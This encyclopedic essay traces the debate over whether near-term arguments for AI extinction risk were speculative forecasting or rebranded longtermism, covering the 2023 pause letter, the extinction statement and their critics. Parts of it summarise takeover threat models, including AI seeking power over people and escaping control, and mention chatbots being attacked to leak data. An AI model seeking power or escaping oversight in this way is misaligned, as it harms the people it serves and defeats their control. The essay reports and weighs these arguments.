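# The charge that short AGI timelines were speculation and the near-term case for AI risk a rebranding of longtermism

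## Background: how extinction from AI came to be presented as a near-term danger

Some AI researchers, philosophers and philanthropists believe that sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and kill everyone. For years most people, including many who shared this worry, treated it as a "long-term" concern, and some of its best-known defenders appealed to the interests of people not yet born. From 2022 some of those who were worried shifted their emphasis, arguing that the technology might arrive within a few decades, so the danger fell on people already alive and nobody needed a theory about the far future to care about it. Critics, many of them scholars of AI's present harms, replied throughout the dispute that the short forecasts were speculation and that the new argument was the old philosophy of the far future without the label.

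### The terms of the dispute

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill proposed the term "longtermism" in 2017 and later distinguished two versions of the idea. Ordinary longtermism holds that protecting the interests of future generations should be a key moral priority, while strong longtermism holds that it should be *the* key priority. The argument for the strong version is that if humanity survives, people not yet born may outnumber the living many times over, so almost any lasting effect on their prospects outweighs what happens this century. Derek Parfit had earlier argued for the underlying idea in *Reasons and Persons*, where he compared a nuclear war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone. He supposed that most people think the two about equally bad, but he thought the second far worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for thousands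 of years. Longtermism found many of its followers in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, for instance through a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Extinction risk is the narrower danger that every human dies. "Global catastrophic risk" covers any disaster on a world scale, including one from which humanity would recover. These distinctions separate people who otherwise agree. Someone who cares only about people alive today would fear a plague that kills 99% of them almost as much as one that kills everyone. A longtermist may think the deaths of the last 1% matter more than all the others, because they would also prevent future generations from existing.

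Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and two people who give dates for it may mean different things. Partly for that reason, several forecasters prefer the term "transformative AI". In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy defined this as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She made the definition measurable by tying it to growth, with the world economy doubling about every two and a half years instead of the current 25 or so. The definition does not involve danger, and an economy growing that fast might be perfectly safe to live in. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, usually given as the probability that it arrives by a certain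 year.

### How AGI got the label "long-term"

Before 2022, there seemed to be a settled division of labour between "near-term" researchers, who studied privacy, biased algorithms, self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons, and "long-term" researchers, who studied AGI and superintelligence. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that people using these labels conflated four different things: how advanced the AI was, how far off its effects on society were, how certain those effects were, and how extreme they were. Even a single author could switch between them, defining "near-term" by date and "long-term" by the power of the technology.

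Danger from AGI was therefore called "long-term" for several reasons, only one of which was its distance in time. Even if AGI were certain to arrive in 2030, its dangers would still count as "long-term" in capability and extremity on Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme, and perhaps in certainty too, since nobody had seen such a system misbehave. They quote Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison combines distance in time with unfamiliarity, since nobody has set foot on Mars and it is hard to see how anyone could work on the problem.

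The older case for taking AI risk seriously did not depend on when superhuman AI would arrive. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. Bostrom thought the stakes were large enough to justify early work, however distant the event. The people who recast the argument in 2022 made it depend on timing, replacing a contested claim in moral philosophy with a contested forecast. Much of the later dispute follows from that change.

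### The argument of 2022

Neel Nanda's *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* made an early version of the near-term case in February 2022 (the abbreviations stand for effective altruism and existential risk). Nanda had recently joined the AI company Anthropic and worked full-time on AI safety. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, gave people alive now priority over distant generations, and did not really identify as a longtermist, but he found that these views made no important difference to what he did. His argument rested mainly on two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20%, with high uncertainty. He thought that effective altruists who opened with the moral worth of distant generations were adding a step at which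 a newcomer could drop out.

He also sketched why the 1% might be right. Evolution produced the human brain under severe constraints, such as scarce energy and the width of the birth canal, so engineers may well surpass it. Gorillas survive essentially because humans want them to, and people could end up in a similar position beside a cleverer machine. AI systems find unexpected ways to meet their objectives, and specifying the right objective is notoriously hard. A system might have reason to seek power over people if it had superhuman skill at some important tasks, could make and carry out plans, and understood what it means to hold such power. Nanda took this last part from a longer report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and granted that it was "by no means obvious". He also granted, in a concession critics might have made more of, that the philosophical claims he was setting aside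 may be much more important after all for a reader who rejects the probabilities.

Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander made the same case more sharply in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), and afterwards apologised to Nanda for having repeated him without noticing. Alexander started from Cotra's forecasts, which compared AI's computing needs with those of biological brains and evolution, and gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In terms he admitted were meant to provoke, he told readers younger than about 50 that unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, "might kill you and everyone you know". He presumably chose that age because a person of 50 in 2022 would be 80 in 2052. He argued that the same held for other supposedly longtermist causes, since the average pandemic project that the longtermist funds paid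 for was meant to stop a pandemic in the next 10 or 30 years.

Alexander did not think longtermism false, and he said that philosophers whom it truly moves should say so. For everyone else, he saw advantages in saying "you might die." Listeners don't first have to accept a controversial moral premise, they cannot so easily complain that the speaker neglects people suffering today, and they will direct any objection to the question that most needs settling, which is whether the chance is really high. MacAskill replied that he would still rather promote longtermism, since it was closer to what he fundamentally believed.

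Van der Merwe and Stafforini pointed out in *AI takeoff, longtermism vs. existential risk, and probability discounting* (2022) that replacing "longtermism" with "existential risk" still brings in the far future, because the standard definition of an existential risk refers to humanity's long-term potential. They added that Alexander may simply have meant extinction. His argument does work better with that word, because everyone dying is bad for the people who die, whatever one thinks about the far future.

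Later in 2022 the journalist Matthew Yglesias discussed the issue for a general readership in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. He had previously described people worried about AI as having unusual ideas about time, and he now thought this confused everybody. Their actual claim was that current research programmes had a significant chance of causing human extinction within 20 to 40 years. He considered this factual claim very controversial, but thought that "we should try really hard to stop that" added no further controversy. He compared the situation to someone inspecting a malaria charity and discovering a new parasite likely to wipe out humanity within the lifespan of people now alive. The inspector would have to persuade others that the parasite was real, but would not need to convert them to the worldview that had sent the inspector there.

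By then Cotra had also moved her median forecast for transformative AI, the year by which she thought its arrival as likely as not, from 2050 to 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the change in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a commenter added that she now put the probability of arrival by 2030 at about 15%. Yglesias concluded that an AI takeover might come before a new roof needed replacing.

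### Two sums

How much does a near date buy? Take Alexander's 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2052 and multiply it by the chance of catastrophe if it does arrive. Cotra's forecast contains no such number, because it concerns arrival alone. With 10% as an illustration:

0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05

That is a one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies by mid-century. Multiplying it by Alexander's rounded population of seven billion gives 350 million expected deaths, though in nineteen cases out of twenty nobody dies. Using the forecast for 2031 instead of 2052 gives 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, which is also Nanda's minimum.

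These figures are proportional to the illustrative 10%. If it were 1%, the danger by 2052 would be one in two hundred, or 35 million expected deaths. If it were one in ten thousand, the danger would be 0.005%, or 350,000 expected deaths, fewer than malaria kills in a year. One commenter on Alexander's post argued that the urgency of the near-term version depends on a probability of the order of 1% or tens of percent, and that the arguments for numbers that high are "usually brittle". He himself relied on a feeling built up over years of working on the subject, and he did not think his testimony was a great argument for others.

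The other sum is Alexander's own, and it compares prices. A one-in-a-million cut in the chance of apocalypse saves, in expectation, a millionth of seven billion lives:

7,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 7,000 lives

Alexander estimated that saving 7,000 lives through charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, such as those that prevent malaria, costs about $30 million, or roughly $4,300 a life. A donor who cares only about people alive today should therefore prefer work on extinction if $30 million spent on it lowers the risk by more than a millionth. Alexander doubted that anyone could calculate effects so small, but he supposed that $30 million well spent would lower the risk by much more than that. He gave no example of a project that had met this threshold.

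At the same rate, a programme costing $1 billion has to lower the risk by about one in 30,000. If the total danger is 5%, the programme needs to remove only one part in 1,500 of it, which sounds modest. If the total danger is one in ten thousand, the programme must remove a third of it. A donor can therefore share all of Alexander's values and still give the money to malaria nets, simply because they think the risk is lower.

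Unlike the near-term case, the longtermist case holds up under almost any doubt about the probability. Another commenter observed that spending $30 million to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million might not persuade a pessimist, but that the case becomes very strong once you count "an extra 10^30" future people. With that many lives at stake, the $30 million would be worth spending even to cut the risk by seven in 10^27.

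Alexander constructed one example in which the two camps would choose differently. The choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would choose to prevent the war without hesitation. But Alexander had to assume that the poverty effort was certain to succeed to make the two options equal, and he thought such ties almost never come up in practice.

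Not everyone on his own side agreed that the argument could so easily leave out future people. Yglesias reports that the forecaster Eli Lifland stress-tested it and concluded that one does need to count them to *prioritise* existential risk over other good causes. Yglesias answered that ranking causes is "a little bit fake". He argued that an ordinary person soon runs out of useful things to do about AI, and he himself wrote an occasional column about it while giving a tenth of his subscription revenue to global health. That is sensible for a columnist, but it does not settle the question for a foundation with a billion dollars, which has to rank causes.

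### The four premises and the charges against them

Taken together, Nanda, Alexander and Yglesias were defending an argument with four premises. Each of the critics' main charges bears on a different one.

| Premise of the near-term case | Charge that attacks it |
|---|---|
| AGI or transformative AI may well arrive within the lifetimes of people now living. | The forecasts are hype and extrapolation. |
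| If it arrives, there is a real chance that it kills everyone. | Extinction stays hypothetical at any date. |
| People can do something useful about it now. | The warnings serve AI companies and draw effort away from harms that people can already fix. |
| Concern for living people is therefore enough to make it a priority. | Longtermism still does the work under another name. |

Defenders and critics have often argued about different premises. A shorter timeline strengthens the premise about arrival but does not by itself strengthen the premise about catastrophe. If the chance of disaster given AGI is negligible, it is negligible whether AGI arrives in 2031 or 2052. A critic who shows that a particular forecast was careless has not shown that the technology is safe. The premise about useful work got the least attention in 2022. Nanda called his own research on interpretability, the attempt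 to see what goes on inside AI systems, a fairly robust bet, but conceded that it is harder to reduce risk from a kind of AI that nobody has yet invented.

Refuting any of the first three premises would defeat the argument for everyone, but the charge of rebranding works differently. Proof that most of the argument's advocates were privately longtermists would reveal something about them, but it would not affect the case made by Nanda, who is not a longtermist. Hidden commitments would still matter wherever longtermism and concern for people alive today recommend different things, and several commenters on Alexander's post gave examples. Bunkers that let a few thousand people outlast a pandemic look excellent if the goal is the survival of the species, but poor if the goal is to save as many living people as possible. Someone who cares only about this generation would also be content to reduce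 the risk for one lifetime, whereas a longtermist wants it to stay low permanently.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the argument spread beyond blogs. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November and had just followed it with a stronger model, GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts were to write shared safety rules under independent audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic content,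 liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" raised several kinds of danger. It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether all jobs should be automated, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". The body of the letter does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", or mention future generations. The footnotes cite work from both sides of the later dispute, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

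Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signers first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. More than 1,100 people signed within the first days, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and its page for the letter now shows 31,810.

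The letter's signers did not necessarily share its drafters' beliefs. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 people, nearly all of them early signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of those who answered. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not, in the words of one anonymous contributor, "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. They worried about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, the concentration of power and the speed of the race itself. The sample is small and self-selected, and the paper was written for a university course, but this direct testimony is hard to reconcile with the view that the letter was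 a longtermist manifesto backed by a thousand longtermists.

The second document was a single sentence, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might make it easier. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed on the day of release. This time the signatories included the heads of the leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, as did Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several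 professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed, and calls it "crucial" to address the harms that people already suffer from AI.

Neither document gives a date for AGI. The one-sentence statement of May does not mention time, and in the press release Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, spoke only of "future AI systems" and said it was "not too early" to put guardrails in place. The closest thing to a timeline is in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a week after the pause letter. Its staff wrote that they assumed AGI to be "possible and sooner than many expected", but they named no year and added that they might be wrong. A six-month halt in 2023 would be an odd response to a danger thought to be a century away,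 so the letter's drafters surely had a near date in mind. But they also listed misinformation and job losses, which do not require AGI.

The two famous texts contain no forecast to check, so a charge of bad forecasting against the near-term case has to rest on the work of Cotra, Alexander and their successors. The pause letter is open to a different complaint, because it claimed that current AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Critics attacked this claim almost at once. In the comments under the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Mark Alfano complained of an "embarrassing amount of AI-hype" and mocked the letter's "allusion to AGI and longtermism", though the word "longtermism" does not appear in the letter.

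## What AI ethics scholars answered in 2023

Unlike Alfano, four other critics of the pause letter were cited in it. Its first footnote listed a 2021 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, the four objected to the citation and, more seriously, denied that anyone was building the kind of machine the drafters feared. If they were right, forecasts of when it would arrive were irrelevant.

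### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked how big language models should get. They defined a language model as a system trained to predict text, such as the next word. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while its Switch-C, from early 2021, had about 1.6 trillion. Bender and her colleagues thought that laboratories were competing over size without considering the downsides or who would bear them.

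Part of the harm was environmental. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) cited an estimate that one procedure for designing and training a large model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. The paper argued that the people most harmed by climate change also benefit least from the models. It noted that the Maldives will probably be under water by 2100, and that nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language of the islands.

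The training text was another problem, because young people and people in rich countries write more of the web, and scraping more of it does not make the sample fairer. Bender and colleagues expected models to pick up the racist and sexist associations in that text, amplify them, and put text on the web that later models would learn from. They wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could document.

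The paper's title comes from its argument about meaning. A language pairs forms, such as the words on a page, with meanings, and a model that learns from text alone gets only the forms. Readers supply the meanings by imagining an author and working out what that author must have intended, and they do this just as readily when there is no author. Bender and colleagues concluded that a language model strings words together by their probabilities "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They did not accept high test scores as evidence of understanding, since other researchers had found models exploiting accidental cues in the questions and doing worse once the cues were gone.

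They expected machine-generated text to do more harm as it became more fluent, because people tend to trust fluent text even when nobody is accountable for it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them".

None of this concerns machines that outwit people, but the drafters of the pause letter cited the 2021 paper for the sentence "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, defended the footnote in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). He said that citing people meant only that they would endorse the sentence. Even by that rule it was a bad citation, because Bender and colleagues did not think that such systems existed. Bender and colleagues did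 want research to turn away from ever larger models, however, and the drafters likewise wanted to step back from a "race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models".

### The statement of 31 March 2023

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google in a dispute over the 2021 paper. Their central argument, given at the start, is that the harms from "so-called AI" are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They conclude that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

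They accused the drafters of addressing none of the harms already under way, and named three. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms. Synthetic media reproduce oppression and damage the "information ecosystem". Power is concentrating in a few hands, which worsens social inequality.

This was only partly fair, since the drafters had asked about propaganda, made proposals on audits and liability, and written that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide such matters. But the letter doesn't mention racial bias, artists whose work companies take without payment, or the Kenyan contractors who, according to press reports, earned poverty wages for reading graphic material so that ChatGPT would not repeat it. Gebru and colleagues cited as an example another of the letter's footnotes, which listed eugenics among technologies with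 "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had halted. They pointed out that eugenics has harmed actual people since the nineteenth century and still does.

Gebru and colleagues criticized phrases such as "powerful digital minds" as hype that inflates what the systems can do and suggests a sentient being is behind the text. They argued that people then trust a chatbot's output without checking it and blame the software when something goes wrong, although its builders are responsible. They traced the drafters' interest in hypothetical risks to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology.

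The scholars said that people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, that organisations building these systems should have to document and disclose their training data and model design, and that the builders should answer for what their products output. Coldewey (2023) stressed in the TechCrunch article *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* that lawmakers could adopt such measures at once. He added his own example of a present harm, the police use of Clearview AI's face recognition in a case against an innocent man.

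Despite the tone of the exchange, the two sides agreed on several points. Both wanted to hold developers liable, and Gebru and colleagues endorsed the proposal to watermark synthetic media, which they had themselves raised in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology executives should not make the decisions about AI, but added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not either. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants who face automated borders, gig workers, artists, and workers traumatised by content filtering.

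Gebru and colleagues disagreed with the pause letter's drafters about what a pause would achieve. They wrote that the race to build larger systems was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". In their view, companies had chosen it for profit, and governments could make them choose differently. They thought a six-month halt would slow the race without changing its direction. The drafters had also written of giving society "a chance to adapt", whereas Gebru and colleagues wanted machines that adapt to people.

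### Other replies from the field

Bender answered separately on Twitter. She welcomed the letter's question about propaganda but, Reuters reported, called some of its other claims "unhinged". She agreed that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race, but said nobody had developed a "digital mind" or was developing one. According to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* (2023), she said her real worries in 2021 had been people concentrating power, reproducing oppression, and damaging the information and natural ecosystems.

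Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", a point that applies to any rule of this type. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, where Mitchell also worked, argued in Wired that April for more transparency and accountability instead of a halt to research.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to the letter, though it had cited her work too. Her cited paper is about how existing and near-term AI could make existential risks worse. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023) quotes her as saying that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", which include climate change. This is a near-term case for taking existential risk seriously that doesn't depend on any forecast of AGI, but neither side made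 much use of it.

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender replied to the May 2023 extinction statement in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (August 2023). Their list of present dangers included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toy, because users phrase prompts as questions and take the output as answers. In their view, such systems had no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason".

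Hanna and Bender's complaint about evidence was stronger. OpenAI's staff had reported that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but OpenAI would not release or even describe those data, so nobody outside could test the claim. In 2023 outsiders had no sure way to tell whether a model had worked out an answer or seen it before. Hanna and Bender called such work "junk science" and said the same of the *Sparks* paper, which the pause letter's drafters had also cited.

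Not everyone in AI ethics went as far as Bender. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where Bender and colleagues had presented the 2021 paper, is the main academic venue for research on AI's social harms. In June 2023 its executive committee issued a short statement welcoming the growing calls for AI that protects the public. The committee wrote that the field had long anticipated harm from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and that policymakers should use the tools they already had. The statement did not mention extinction. More than 250 people signed it, including Gebru and several researchers known for their work on catastrophic risk, such as Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden White House, also signed. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech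 researchers co-sign new statement* (2023), she cited a working group that wanted urgent attention both for present harms and for "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon".

### Why a nearer date would change nothing

Bender and her allies had an argument against the near-term case that applies whatever year the forecasters pick. Forecasters tend to treat GPT-3, GPT-4 and their successors as stages on the way to AGI. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) instead placed them in a line of descent from ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. Given "You hate me", it would reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary knew what it was and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Bender granted that today's chatbots are far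 more complex, but maintained that at bottom they too are "only manipulating linguistic form". If so, someone who extrapolates from one model to the next is measuring improvement in the illusion of understanding rather than progress toward AGI.

Bender declined to define "artificial intelligence" because people apply the term to protein-structure predictors, chess programs, translation software and chatbots, and the shared name makes them look like a single thing that can learn anything. She argued that definitions appealing to human intelligence rest on a concept that is itself ill-defined and has roots in race science. She also asked whether a system counts as AI when it can do something that only people could do before, or only when it can do anything people can do. A pocket calculator meets the looser standard, while testing for the stricter one could never be finished because nobody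 has a list of everything people can do.

This is worse for AGI than for AI, because "general" is part of the name. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that engineers can't establish that such a system is safe the way they do for a bridge or a drug, because a system meant for every use has no specification to test against. Companies usually rely instead on scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Bender objects that a score covers only the questions in the set, and that inferring a general capability from it requires a theory of how the system gets its answers.

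The sentence "AI may kill everyone by 2052" also leaves out who would be responsible. Somebody would have to train the system, sell it, and connect it to whatever it used to do the killing. Bender took from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum a list of ways blame disappears around computers: many people work on each system, software licences disclaim liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and it is easy to blame the machine. A timeline arguably adds to the problem by treating AGI as an event to predict, like an eclipse, rather than something companies are deciding to attempt.

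On this view, it was uninformative that Cotra moved her forecast from 2050 to 2040. The change gave people no more reason to hurry than a forecast that the first perpetual-motion machine would arrive ten years sooner.

Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. The complaint about definitions works against anyone who gives a date for "AGI" without defining it. It is weaker against Cotra, who used economic growth as her yardstick, and Nanda, who described a dangerous system by a few specific abilities. Neither argument needs a list of everything people can do. A vague word can also refer to something dangerous, as "mob" does.

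The point about responsibility is right, but people who wanted a pause could accept all of it, since asking companies to stop assumes they have a choice. A firm can also be wholly to blame for something it has lost control of, like the owner of a dam that bursts. The conclusion that dates are irrelevant therefore depends on the claim about imitation. If language models can only recombine what people have written, they will not turn into the systems that Nanda described, and what anyone calls those systems hardly matters.

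### From *The AI Con* to September 2026

Hanna and Bender kept to this position as the models improved. The publisher's summary of their book *The AI Con* (2025) describes fears about AI as symptoms of the hype that corporations use to justify data theft and devalue human creativity. In the book they argued that "Doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "Boosters", who expect abundance, both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. They called the evidence for the Doomers' scenarios thin, or even "nonexistent". In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies' latest warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

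By September 2026 the warnings had reached an unusual range of American politicians, from allies of Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) offered a reading list to anxious friends and relatives. It described an industry subculture that believes it is building "a machine god" and quoted the two passages from *The AI Con* unchanged. Its recommendations included an essay by Eryk Salvaggio disputing that OpenAI's models had "escaped containment" and a recent interview in which Gebru called the talk of doom a distraction.

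### The claim about imitation after the results of 2026

Nineteen days after that newsletter, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that month that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, mostly from a single prompt. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found in November that about 45% of the papers came with proofs that software can check.

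Another result followed on 24 November. Mathematicians had wondered for decades how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers must grow with the size of the grids. Andreas Maier reported that month that OpenAI's system had proved that, for grids with *n* rows and columns, the work must grow as about *n* to the power 2.25. Many researchers had expected the power to be 2. In programming, Jarred Sumner reported in July 2026 that one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude had moved the Bun project, some 535,000 lines of code, to another programming language in 11 days.

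These results answer Hanna and Bender's best objection from 2023, that a model's apparently new solution might be in its secret training data. Training data cannot contain the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. The matrix result also counts against the idea that models are parrots, since a system that repeated what experts write would have tended towards their guess of 2.

The argument that readers supply the meaning also does not apply to them. A person might find sense in fluent nonsense, but a proof checker tests each step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if a single step is wrong. Similarly, a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, does not accept code just because it looks right.

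Bender could reply that the 2021 paper concerned systems trained to predict text, and that laboratories have since added training that rewards correct answers. That may defend the paper as an account of the models of its day, but not her 2026 article, which applied the same description to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A better reply is that formal mathematics and programming are the fields where form is enough. A proof is valid because of how its symbols are arranged, whatever anyone takes them to mean, so a machine without access to meaning might well excel there.

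If that is correct, saying that a system is "only manipulating form" no longer tells anyone what it cannot do, since manipulating form includes settling questions that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Whether there is any understanding behind the proofs remains an open question in philosophy, but it matters little to the near-term case. Nanda's argument requires a system that is very good at consequential tasks, whether or not it understands them.

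Much of the ethics scholars' case never relied on the charge that short AGI timelines were speculation. However capable other AI systems become, a false face-recognition match can put an innocent person in jail, and the contractors who filter graphic text need decent pay and conditions. Some of the complaints grow more serious as the models improve. A system that can rewrite half a million lines of code in 11 days threatens programmers' jobs more than one that only parrots text, and it gives more power to the few companies that own it. The demand that builders answer for their products also becomes more pressing, and they can meet it without anyone first settling what AGI is.

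The demand for disclosure also stands. Anyone can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the model arrived at it, but no software can determine the right welfare decision, medical opinion or translation of a Facebook post. In those fields people still have to rely on the company's benchmarks and its description of its own data, so Bender's warning about reading general ability into test scores fully applies.

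The argument that the date does not matter fails, because once systems can do original work, it is reasonable to ask when they will be able to do most kinds of it, even if "most" is imprecise. None of the proofs shows that such systems would want anything, escape anyone's control or kill anybody. But the claim that AI only imitates had allowed critics to dismiss both AGI and the catastrophe it might cause. Without that claim, they need a separate reason to expect that very capable systems would remain under control.

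## Sceptics who granted long-run questions but rejected the warnings

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that a system endangers humanity only if it acquires power, and that ordinary institutions can prevent that. In 2023, though, they mostly objected to how other people had framed the danger. Their argument did not rest on the claim that language models only imitate, and by 2025 they expected AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely.

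### Three worries and their present-day versions

Kapoor and Narayanan answered the pause letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They agreed with the drafters that misinformation, the effect on jobs and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but complained that the drafters had chosen a futuristic version of each and ignored the version that was already hurting people.

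The drafters feared a flood of machine-made propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that propaganda is easy to write and the difficulty is getting people to see it. Open models able to write it had been available for some time, and nobody had made prominent use of them for that purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan worried more about people trusting plausible text that was wrong. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

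On jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan objected to the drafters' reliance on GPT-4's exam results, since an exam designed for people is a poor measure of how useful a model is at work. They called the passage "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a product's inflated claims. They expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies, as had already happened to the artists whose work trained image generators and to ChatGPT's underpaid contractors. They argued that a pause would help neither group, but that a tax on AI companies could at least help fund the arts.

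On loss of control, they recognised "the need to think about the long-term impact of AI", but said that science-fiction worries had drawn resources away from security. Users had already got nearly every chatbot to reveal confidential details. Existing models were also vulnerable to attackers who, once companies connected chatbots to email and other software, might steal personal data, shut down systems or release a worm that copied itself from one machine to the next.

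Kapoor and Narayanan largely used "speculative" to mean that nobody had yet seen the harm on any scale. That described the situation in March 2023, and later events could change it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also objected to the remedy. The drafters had cited technologies that society had halted, such as human cloning, but the two thought this "containment mindset" suited nuclear weapons better than software. Language models cost far less to build than a bomb, the cost was falling, and the know-how was already widespread. A four-gigabyte version of Meta's model LLaMA, roughly as capable as GPT-3, ran on a 2020 MacBook Air, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed regulating AI through product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine, a personal assistant and a medical application.

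### "Rogue humans" and the extinction statement
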